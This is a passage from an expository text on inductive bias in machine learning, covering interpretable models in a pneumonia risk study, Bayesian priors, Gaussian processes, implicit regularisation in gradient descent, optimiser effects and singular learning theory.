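where g is a fixed function, such as one that converts a probability into a score, and training chooses the shape of each f. Linear regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. A reader can plot each f and see what its feature contributes at every value.

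In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom died. They wanted to predict the risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. The model had one term for each of 46 features and ten more for pairs of features. On 4,352 held-out patients it reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, the standard linear model for probabilities. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

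In the model, having asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. This pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in his lecture slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without intensive care their risk is much higher, so using the model to decide whom to send home would endanger them. Testing the model on held-out patients could not reveal this danger, because those with asthma had also received intensive care.

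Researchers had already seen this pattern in a mid-1990s project, when a program that learned written rules produced the rule that asthma implies lower risk. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, and the team assumed they had learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, but decided not to use them because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they contained. It preferred logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could change.

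A clinician can see the problem in the additive model's graph for asthma, where the risk score is lower for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues propose deleting the term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the score. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the old rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the earlier team had not known of those patterns.

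This is good evidence that readable terms can expose a shortcut that accuracy scores miss. But recognising the error in the graph required already knowing that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, and the correct height for the redrawn term could not be estimated from the records. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining might not fix the problem, because correlated features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect. Whether the term needs repair depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original model is right for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive.

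### Experiments on readable models

Caruana and colleagues examined a whole model before anyone used it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether readable models also help people who see one prediction at a time. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression model. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The first three experiments also varied whether the model had two features or eight. Every version made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

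To test whether participants would catch the model's errors, the researchers used apartments that it overpriced. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. The researchers measured how far participants moved away from that estimate. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if seeing the weights had no effect.

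| Experiment | Participants | Design | Effect of visible weights on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to US levels | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants first gave their own estimate, before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Less correction without the warning (p < 0.001), no significant difference with it |

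Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw the eight-feature model without weights, even though following the model would have improved their estimates.

The researchers think information overload caused people who were busy with the numbers to overlook the odd combination of rooms. The effect of the warning in the fourth experiment supports this. The researchers suggest that software should flag unusual cases and that people should make their own estimate before seeing the model's.

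The participants were not specialists, and all the experiments used one kind of model in one domain, so doctors reading a risk model might behave differently. The results also concern users who handle individual cases, and provide little evidence about auditors who examine a model in advance. The researchers designed the misleading apartments by reading the model's weights, which showed that extra bathrooms would raise the predicted price too much. They note that this would have been harder with a model whose internals they could not see.

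## Bayesian methods and what their priors reveal

Least squares, ridge and lasso each return one set of weights, even when many sets fit the data equally well. A Bayesian method instead keeps all the hypotheses and uses Bayes' rule to turn their prior probabilities, P(h), into posterior probabilities, P(h | data):

P(h | data) = P(data | h) · P(h) / P(data)

The likelihood, P(data | h), is the probability of the observed data if hypothesis h is true. P(data) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. To predict an output, the method averages over the hypotheses:

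P(output | input, data) = Σ P(output | input, h) · P(h | data)

The inductive bias of a Bayesian method lies in its hypotheses, prior and likelihood, and someone has to write all three down before the calculation can start. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule then determines every later inference. This seems to give an auditor a complete list of assumptions to question, but the list is useful only if the auditor can work out what the assumptions imply.

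### The number game

Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, describes a game in which a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. A learner sees a few accepted numbers and has to guess the others. Suppose the examples are 2, 8, 16 and 64. The hypothesis "powers of two" covers 6 numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), while "even numbers" covers 50. If each example is a random draw from the accepted numbers, a hypothesis that covers k numbers gives each example a probability of 1/k. The likelihoods of the four examples are then (1/6)⁴ and (1/50)⁴, so the data favour "powers of two" by

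(50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800 to 1

before counting the priors. After the single example 16, the ratio is only about 8 to 1.

The prior is still essential. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" covers four numbers, so its likelihood is five times that of "powers of two", and only a low prior probability can keep it from being the more probable hypothesis. Tenenbaum leaves this hypothesis out. His 5,083 hypotheses are familiar mathematical properties, such as odd, square or prime, and intervals of consecutive numbers, with half of the prior probability on each group.

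Eight volunteers played the game. After one example they gave most numbers similar ratings, but after seeing the examples 2, 8, 16 and 64 they accepted the powers of two and rejected almost everything else. Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91% of the variation in their ratings. This fell to 74% when the likelihood ignored the size of each hypothesis, and to 47% when the model used the single best hypothesis instead of averaging over hypotheses. The experiment supports the model as a description of how people guess, but doesn't show whether their guesses are right.

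The 4,800 to 1 ratio depends on how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked numbers without regard to the program and then reported which ones it accepted, every hypothesis that classifies those numbers correctly would have the same likelihood, and the four examples would not favour "powers of two" over "even numbers". Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people favour smaller hypotheses more often when they know that the examples come from the concept, but not consistently. The examples look the same either way, so an auditor has to ask how the developers collected them.

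### The two-sensor machine

Suppose the prior for each weight in the two-sensor machine is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the training data contain no noise. The data require w1 + w2 to equal 2 exactly, so the posterior covers only pairs of the form

w1 = 1 + u, w2 = 1 − u

Under the prior, w1 − w2 has variance 2 and is independent of w1 + w2, so the data leave its distribution unchanged. Since u is half of this difference, it has mean 0 and variance 1/2. The posterior mean is (1, 1), the same pair that NumPy's least-squares routine returns.

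When both sensors read 3, the output is 3(1 + u) + 3(1 − u) = 6 for every u, so the prediction has no spread. When the second sensor reads 0, the output is 3(1 + u), with mean 3 and standard deviation 3·√(1/2), or about 2.1. The mean is as wrong as NumPy's answer, but the spread gives an engineer a reason to distrust that mean.

The prior alone determines the size of this spread.

| Prior standard deviation of each weight | Prediction with the second sensor at 0 | Distance of the correct output, 6, from the mean |
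|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 ± 0.2 | 14 standard deviations |
| 1 | 3 ± 2.1 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 10 | 3 ± 21 | 0.14 standard deviations |

More data from working sensors would not change any row, because w1 − w2 has no effect on the output while the readings agree. The data are evidence against the first prior, under which a total weight of 2 is 14 standard deviations from the expected value, but they give little reason to choose between the other two. An engineer who knew that the second sensor was more likely to fail could centre the prior on (2, 0), and the prediction would become 6 ± 2.1.

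Ridge regression gives the most probable weights under the same posterior, but not the posterior's spread around them. If the noise in the outputs has variance σ² and each weight has prior variance τ² around 0, ridge regression finds these weights when λ = σ²/τ². Researchers call them the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate.

### Comparing whole classes of hypotheses

P(data) is also called the marginal likelihood, and Bayesians use it to compare classes of hypotheses. It is high for a class if the hypotheses in it, weighted by their prior probabilities, give the observed data a high average probability.

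For example, an engineer could compare the linear formula with the hand-written rule "double the larger reading". Suppose the outputs have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the first training example has both sensors at 3 and an output of 6. Under the standard normal prior, the linear class's prediction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the probability density at 6 is about 0.035. The hand-written rule predicts 6 ± 0.1, with a density of about 4 at 6. This one example therefore favours the rule by about 115 to 1, because the linear class also gave probability to many outputs that did not occur. But "double the smaller reading" has the same marginal likelihood as "double the larger reading", and it outputs 0 when a sensor fails.

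The marginal likelihood is also sensitive to details of the prior that barely affect predictions. In *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) show that when the data determine a parameter well, raising its prior standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 cuts the marginal likelihood about tenfold but leaves the posterior practically unchanged. Wilson describes a standard textbook example in which the marginal likelihood favours a polynomial of intermediate order. He attributes this to a prior that treats all powers of x alike. With a prior that makes smaller weights more likely on higher powers, the same calculation could favour an arbitrarily high order.

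### Gaussian processes and relevant inputs

A Gaussian process places the prior directly on functions. It treats the outputs at any finite set of inputs as jointly normal, and a formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

where s is the standard deviation of the output before any data arrive and ℓ is the length scale. The kernel sets which inputs count as similar, and an observation at one input affects predictions mainly at similar ones. Take s = 1, ℓ = 1 and a prior mean of 0, and suppose the output at x = 0 is 2. The prediction is then 1.2 ± 0.8 at x = 1 and 0.02 ± 1.0 at x = 3, where it has practically returned to the prior.

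Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, note that the kernel completely determines how functions drawn from a Gaussian process behave. An expert can therefore judge a kernel by asking, for instance, whether the quantity being modelled varies smoothly or repeats every year. The drawback is that the time needed for the basic calculation grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long.

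With several inputs, each can have its own length scale:

k(x, x′) = s²·exp(−½·Σ (xj − x′j)² / ℓj²)

Automatic relevance determination picks the length scales that maximise the marginal likelihood. If the length scale ℓj is very large, the output hardly changes with input j, so short length scales point to the important features. They are an imperfect guide, because a length scale reflects how sharply the output curves more than how much it changes. A feature with a strong linear effect can have a long length scale.

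Correlated inputs cause the same problem here as in regression. The two sensors' readings always agree in the training data, so the sum in the exponent reduces to (x − x′)²·(1/ℓ1² + 1/ℓ2²), and the data can determine only the value of 1/ℓ1² + 1/ℓ2², not ℓ1 and ℓ2 separately. Suppose that value is 1 and the training data thoroughly cover readings from 0 to 10.

| ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Prediction with the first sensor at 3, second at 0 | Spread |
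|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very large | 6 | almost none |
| √2 | √2 | 1.0 | 95% of the prior spread |
| very large | 1 | 0 | almost none |

All three settings have the same marginal likelihood. Software that reports only one of them may identify either sensor as the only relevant input, with no sign that the choice was arbitrary. Averaging over the length scales as well would capture some of this uncertainty, but would require more computation.

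### Simulating data from the prior

Gelman and colleagues recommend judging a prior by the data it would generate. In a prior predictive check, an analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates data with them and asks whether the results are plausible.

Gelman and colleagues use a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters to show why priors matter. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have girls than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points.

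| Prior for the true difference | Posterior estimate |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 8 ± 3.3 points |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 ± 0.5 points |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 ± 0.1 points |

The uniform prior gives a 99.2% chance that attractive parents have more girls. Data simulated from this prior would routinely show enormous differences between groups of parents, even though the prior looks neutral. About 48.5% of babies are girls, and factors such as race or the mother's age shift that figure by roughly half a percentage point or less. A demographer who has never studied Bayesian statistics could therefore object to the uniform prior, so stating the assumptions does make the analysis auditable in a problem this small.

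When a model has many parameters, a prior that looks harmless for each one can be a strong assumption about all of them together, and Gelman and colleagues warn against checking priors one parameter at a time. For example, a standard normal prior lets a single weight fall almost anywhere between −2 and 2, but with 10,000 such weights, the sum of their squares is almost certain to lie within a few per cent of 10,000.

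### Priors on network weights

A Bayesian neural network has a prior on its weights, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. Alberts and Bilionis think these priors are rarely meaningful, because the relationship between weights and outputs is too complex for anyone to see what the prior implies about the function. *laplax* (2025), which presents a software library for Bayesian networks, says that formulating a good prior on uninterpretable weights is "virtually impossible".

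Simulation can still reveal some of a prior's consequences. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) describes a prior predictive check on a 20-layer image classifier with ten classes. Each network drawn from the standard normal prior gave high probability to the same few classes for every image. Averaged over 100 draws, the predictions were close to uniform, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

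The researchers also got better predictions by artificially concentrating the posterior on its most probable weights, which should not help if the prior and likelihood are right. Changing the prior's variance did not remove this "cold posterior" effect. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), priors that allow more extreme weights removed the effect in simple fully connected networks, but priors that improved a larger image network made the effect stronger. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes that the effect has several possible causes. In one earlier experiment, the effect disappeared when researchers stopped adding altered copies of the training images. A poor prior is a plausible cause, but the evidence does not rule out others.

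Some recent work tries to state the prior in terms of functions. Alberts and Bilionis start from a Gaussian process kernel that an expert can interpret and derive a joint prior on the weights, so that networks drawn from this prior approximately follow the Gaussian process. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) pursues the same goal by adjusting the network's activation functions along with its weight priors. An auditor could then examine the kernel, but would also need evidence that the network follows it closely.

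Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, partly defend ordinary normal priors. They argue that these priors suit the symmetries of networks with more units than the task needs, and that they make the posterior smoother and easier to sample. Their simplest case is a network that multiplies its input by

w1,1·w2,1 + w1,2·w2,2 + … + w1,M·w2,M

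where M is the number of hidden units. If the data fix this sum at β, each pair of weights has a covariance of β/M. With β = 2 and M = 100, that is 0.02, and each weight on its own has almost the same distribution as under the prior. The information from the data is spread thinly over 100 pairs. Experiments on larger networks also showed substantial correlations among weights that looked individually uninformative. So even a good posterior offers little to an auditor who inspects the weights one at a time.

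### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayes' rule divides probability among the listed hypotheses even if all of them are false. The posterior can then fail to settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth, contrary to a common expectation. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a simple regression problem in which this happens. For each data point they tossed a simulated coin. On heads, x was random between −1 and 1, and y was noise around 0. On tails, x and y were both exactly 0. The best prediction is always 0, and the flat line that predicts this had substantial prior probability. The other hypotheses were polynomials of degree up to 50. Every hypothesis made the standard but false assumption that the noise is equally large at every x.

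With 100 data points, the Bayesian average overfitted badly. In further experiments with many inputs, the posterior moved towards ever more complex models as the data grew. The points at (0, 0) caused the failure, even though they lie exactly on the correct line, and the standard method did well without them. An average over many different curves can match noise that varies with x, which no single hypothesis on the list can do. The average therefore described the noise better but predicted y worse.

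Grünwald and van Ommen repair the method by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which gives the data less weight relative to the prior. Their algorithm learns the power from the data, and in this case the result was about 0.4. In the neural network experiments, by contrast, sharpening the posterior improved predictions. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data cause such failures. The false assumption was at least explicit in their model, and a plot of the errors against x would have shown it.

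### Inputs unlike the training data

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports that Bayesian networks coped poorly with distribution shift when their posterior was sampled with a slow, highly accurate method. Many people expect such networks to cope well, because an average over hypotheses that disagree should show high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary test photographs, a 20-layer Bayesian network beat the MAP version of the same network by more than 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the MAP network.

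In a standard set of handwritten digit images, the corner pixels are always black, with value 0, so the weights attached to them never affect the training outputs. The posterior for these weights is therefore the same as the prior, and each network sampled from the posterior has random weights there. If noise brightens a corner pixel when the network is used, the random weights pass that noise to the next layer. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training sets these weights to 0, where the prior is highest, so the network ignores the pixel.

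Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout training. In the two-sensor machine, x1 − x2 is always 0, so the posterior for w1 − w2 is the prior. Because that model is linear, the random part averages out and the Bayesian mean equals the MAP prediction. It may not average out in a neural network, because many networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If z is a standard normal weight times a pixel value of 1, the unit's average output is about 0.4, but with the MAP weight of 0 the output is 0.

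To fix this, the researchers propose a prior with very little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. It improved accuracy on most, but not all, kinds of shifted image. In the two-sensor machine, however, it would remove the warning. With a prior variance of 0.0001 for the direction in which the sensors disagree, the model would predict 3 ± 0.02 after a sensor failure, when the correct output is 6. Nobody can tell from the training inputs whether a direction that never varied is safe to ignore, like noise in a corner pixel, or important, like a disagreement between sensors.

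Most Bayesian neural networks in practice use approximations that need less computation, since accurate sampling took hours on eight processors even for small networks. Several of these approximations handle shifted images better than accurate sampling does, because they stay close to maximum a posteriori (MAP) training. Two teams can therefore state the same prior and likelihood but deploy networks that behave differently under distribution shift, so an auditor has to examine the approximation as well as the stated assumptions.

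## Neural networks and the biases that come from training

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues reported training convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on pictures with random labels. The networks fitted the labels, although random labels contain no pattern that could help with new pictures. Yet networks of the same kind generalised well when the labels were real, as Wilson recounts.

This was a puzzle because a network that can fit random labels can fit almost any labels, so its formula rules out hardly any hypotheses. By the counting argument used in the no-free-lunch theorem, nearly all the hypotheses that fit a training set are useless on new cases. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) examines why trained networks nevertheless end up with one of the very few that generalise well.

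Neural networks must have some soft bias even when developers add no penalty to the loss. Part of it is implicit bias, a preference among hypotheses that comes from the training procedure.

### Gradient descent on the two-sensor machine

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the procedure calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and then moves every weight the other way:

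new weight = old weight − η · (gradient for that weight)

The learning rate η sets the size of the steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves time by estimating the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

The loss in the two-sensor machine is (w1 + w2 − 2)²·x². Its derivative with respect to each weight is 2·(w1 + w2 − 2)·x², so every training step adds the same amount to both weights and w1 − w2 keeps its starting value. From (0, 0), the only pair with zero training error that training can reach is (1, 1). From (1, −1), the difference stays at 2, so training ends at (2, 0).

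The table shows three runs with x = 1 and η = 0.1.

| Start | After one step | After two steps | End | Output when the first sensor reads 3 and the second 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.64, 0.64) | (1, 1) | 3 |
| (1, −1) | (1.4, −0.6) | (1.64, −0.36) | (2, 0) | 6 |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.6, 1.4) | (−0.36, 1.64) | (0, 2) | 0 |

All three runs had the same formula, data, loss and final training error. The assumption about broken sensors came from the starting weights, and nobody had stated it.

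Starting weights are usually random. If each is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the final weights from repeated runs follow exactly the Bayesian posterior for this machine under a standard normal prior. A single run gives only one draw from that distribution, so an engineer would not see the spread that would have served as a warning.

### Penalties that nobody wrote down

Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. After two steps from (0, 0), the weights are (0.64, 0.64). Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives the same solution for the same data with λ = 1.125. Stopping early therefore had the same effect here as that penalty.

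In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate such hidden penalties from trained weights. At the minimum of a loss plus a penalty, the two gradients cancel, so the loss gradient that remains after training indicates what the penalty would have been. At (0.64, 0.64), the loss has a gradient of −1.44 for each weight. The ridge penalty's gradient is 2λ·0.64, which cancels it when λ = 1.125. The method recovered known penalties in test cases and the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping in linear regression. The researchers also applied it to dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

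They warn that a good match does not prove that the estimated penalty would reproduce the original model. In the two-sensor case, a lasso penalty with λ = 1.44 cancels the gradient just as well. But retraining with that penalty could produce the weights (1.28, 0), because the lasso penalty is the same for them as for (0.64, 0.64). Both estimates fit the original training run perfectly, but retraining with them can produce models that behave differently when a sensor fails.

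### The preference for simple functions

When a network has several layers, gradient descent tends to learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Suppose a task has two independent components with correct strengths 4 and 1, and a network represents each strength as a product a·b, with one weight in each of two layers. For a component with correct strength s, the loss is ½(s − ab)², and its derivative with respect to a is −b·(s − ab). While b is close to zero, a hardly changes, and while a is close to zero, b hardly changes. Each product therefore starts slowly and then grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so the network learns the component with strength 4 first.

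If a and b start equal, with a product of 0.001, and the steps are very small, the strong component is practically complete at 4.0 by time 2 (where time is the number of steps times the learning rate), while the weak one has reached only 0.05. So for a while the network computes a simpler function than the one it ends with.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe this ordering as a consistent finding for linear networks, which have layers but no nonlinear functions between them. Smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier batches strengthen it. Ordinary networks often behave similarly. Rahaman and colleagues, among others, reported in 2019 that networks fit the slowly varying, or low-frequency, parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. For a target such as sin(x) + sin(10x), a network would usually fit the first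 term much earlier than the second.

Networks also favour simple functions before any training. Mingard and colleagues studied networks with seven binary inputs, which have 128 possible combinations, and one binary output. Such a network can compute any of 2^128 functions. They drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity by how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones.

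The researchers weakened this preference to test whether it affects generalisation. They did so by increasing the size of the random starting weights, which makes complex functions more common in networks whose units use the tanh function. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, networks made many more errors if their starting weights had a standard deviation of 8 rather than 1. An unbiased learner, which picked at random among the functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance. On very complex targets, every learner did badly.

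The weaker preference still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the preference was too weak to offset that growth. In the networks with smaller weights, the stronger preference approximately offset it.

In these experiments, much of the bias comes from the network's design and starting weights. Wilson goes further and argues that networks can generalise without the optimiser's own bias. He cites a study in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as SGD for large networks. In another, researchers drew random weights until they found a set with low loss, and the resulting networks were competitive with ones trained in the ordinary way. His explanation is that weight settings that generalise well fill far more of the space of possible weights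 than settings that overfit.

Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. The random-draw experiments mainly address the first question. An auditor usually has a network that already performs well on held-out data and wants to know which of the many such networks it is, so smaller differences in bias still matter.

### Changing the optimiser

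Some of those differences come from the optimiser. Developers have adopted Muon, a recent optimiser, for its speed, including for the language model DeepSeek-V4. It treats a layer's weights as a matrix and rescales each update so that all its components have about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon removes the strongest-first ordering in linear networks.

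In the example with strengths 4 and 1, each weight now grows at the same constant speed. The weights start near zero, so after time t both products are about t². At time 1 the weak component is complete and the strong one is a quarter complete, and at time 2 both are complete.

Dragutinović and colleagues checked whether this matters in a nonlinear network by training image classifiers on handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel to each image, in a position that depended on the digit, so either the digit or the pixel was enough to determine the label. They then tested the networks on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. Networks trained with SGD mostly classified these images by the digit, while those trained with Muon mostly used the pixel.

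This result depended on the pixel's brightness. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern, and SGD relied on it more than Muon did. So neither optimiser is generally safer against shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not once the model is in use.

Another experiment tested whether a network learns a structure shared by several tasks. The researchers built a linear network with seven input formats and seven output formats for the same four items, and trained it on 14 of the 49 combinations. Both SGD and the simplified Muon fitted these 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave correct outputs for the other 35 combinations, but the network trained with simplified Muon had memorised each training combination separately and failed on most of the 35. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language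 models, showed a similar difference between SGD and Muon when tested on related but unseen data.

These tasks show that a choice developers make for speed can change which rule a network learns from the same data, but they are too small and artificial to show how large language models trained with Muon behave.

The functions inside the units matter too. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 small language models in which they replaced the standard functions with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves on one dataset, froze them and then trained new models from scratch. Only 128 numbers carried over, but they improved results on all seven datasets when the tuning and training data matched. Models with curves tuned on mathematics did worse than standard models on ordinary text and code. Curves tuned on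 scrambled text worked very poorly, so the useful curves must reflect the structure of the text and not just how often each word occurs. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the gains persist in larger ones.

### How networks learn features

Whether a network develops its own features depends partly on the scale of its starting weights and outputs. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by a small factor, its weights had to grow a lot and lined up with the directions that the three units responded to. With a large factor, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

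Researchers call these two regimes "rich" and "lazy". A lazy network acts like a regression on features fixed by its random starting weights, and a kernel determines its behaviour, as in a Gaussian process. Simon and colleagues note that such networks are mathematically convenient but often need more data than networks that learn features.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a formula for what rich networks learn. For a network f, the gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output changes per unit change in each input feature. The average gradient outer product over n training examples is

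G = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x)·∇f(x)ᵀ

G is a table with one row and one column per feature. Each diagonal entry is the average squared sensitivity of the output to that feature. For the two-sensor machine, the diagonal is (4, 0) when the weights are (2, 0), and (1, 1) when the weights are (1, 1), so G shows which sensors the model depends on.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that training makes WᵀW proportional to G, where W is the matrix of weights in the first layer. WᵀW describes how strongly the layer amplifies each combination of inputs. The same relation should hold in each deeper layer, with that layer's inputs in place of the original ones. If so, a network amplifies the features that its output already responds to most.

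The researchers tested this on 121 classification tasks with tabular data and six with images. In networks with five hidden layers, the median correlation between WᵀW and G on the tabular tasks was above 0.85. In a separate demonstration with photographs of faces, the correlation was above 0.97 for the first layer on four tasks. These correlations show that the two matrices resemble each other after training, but not that one produces the other. They proved the relation only for special procedures, such as training one layer at a time. Simon and colleagues call it "heuristic and inexact".

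The formula is still useful for finding out what a network relies on. One network judged whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, with about 91% accuracy, and G indicated that it relied on the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with one person's, accuracy fell by about 4%, compared with about 27% when they replaced the eyes. However, because G is an average, it could miss a feature that strongly affects the output in only one case in a thousand.

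In another experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes from trucks in images that had a small star in one corner, black for one class and white for the other. It soon reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training data and about 80% on the test images. Much later, test accuracy rose to 99.38% as the network began to rely on the star. Researchers call such late improvement "grokking". The star has nothing to do with aeroplanes or trucks, so someone looking only at the test score would not have known that the network was using a shortcut.

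Radhakrishnan and colleagues also built a learner around the formula. It fits a kernel model, calculates G, uses it to rescale the inputs, and repeats. Its leading results on tabular benchmarks show that the procedure can find useful features, but not that neural networks use it. In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026), Cheng, Kiani and colleagues solve a linear version exactly. With unlimited, suitably random data, the first round identifies the input directions that matter, and later rounds only change their relative weights. The process converges to the solution of a regression with a penalty that favours using few directions, although the description of the procedure includes no such penalty. This result does not cover ordinary neural networks.

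### Singular learning theory

A different approach is to work out how much evidence a Bayesian learner needs before it accepts a more complicated solution. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) calls a model regular for a given source of data if exactly one setting of its weights minimises the expected loss and the loss curves upwards from there in every direction. Otherwise the model is singular. The two-sensor machine is singular because every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 2 has the same loss, and neural networks are generally singular too.

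Singular learning theory measures the complexity of a solution by its learning coefficient, λ. This λ is unrelated to the penalty strength in ridge and lasso, which has the same symbol. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2. In the two-sensor machine, the loss rises only when w1 + w2 changes, so λ is 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one weight. Solutions in broad, flat regions have low coefficients because many nearby weight settings do almost equally well.

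For a region of weights around one solution, the theory gives

free energy ≈ n·loss + λ·log n

where n is the number of training examples, the loss is the average per example, and the logarithm is natural. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to e^(−free energy), so lower is better. The second term arises because, as n grows, only weights with nearly the lowest loss in the region still count. The share of the prior on those weights shrinks roughly as n^(−λ).

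Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 60.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 504 |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,453 |
| 54,500 | 5,559 | 5,559 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,691 |

The simple solution is more probable as long as 0.01·n is less than 50·log n, which holds until n reaches about 54,500 examples. The transition is sharp. At 10,000 examples the simple solution is about e³⁶⁰ times as probable as the accurate one, while at 100,000 the accurate one is about e⁴²⁴ times as probable as the simple one. These figures ignore smaller terms in the formula.

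*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a danger for AI systems that are supposed to follow complicated human instructions. Unlike in the two-sensor machine, the data in this example do determine the right behaviour, because the accurate solution has the lower loss. Yet a Bayesian learner with too few examples still settles on a simpler, less accurate one. If the accurate solution follows all of a long set of instructions and the simpler one ignores the rare exceptions, even a dataset with no mistakes could lead to the wrong behaviour.

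However, the formula describes a Bayesian posterior, and ordinary training does not sample from one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD need not find the weights the posterior makes most probable. They suggest that the number of training steps may play a role similar to n. In one study they cite, transformers learning a regression task first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to a memorised solution with a higher estimated λ. This is the order the theory would predict.

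Mingard and colleagues provide further support. In their experiments with seven inputs, SGD reached particular functions about as often as the Bayesian posterior predicted, and they cite a similar match for other datasets and network designs. But the match is approximate, and the Muon experiments show that two optimisers can reach different solutions from the same data, so a threshold such as 54,500 is not a forecast for a real training run.

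### Benign overfitting and double descent

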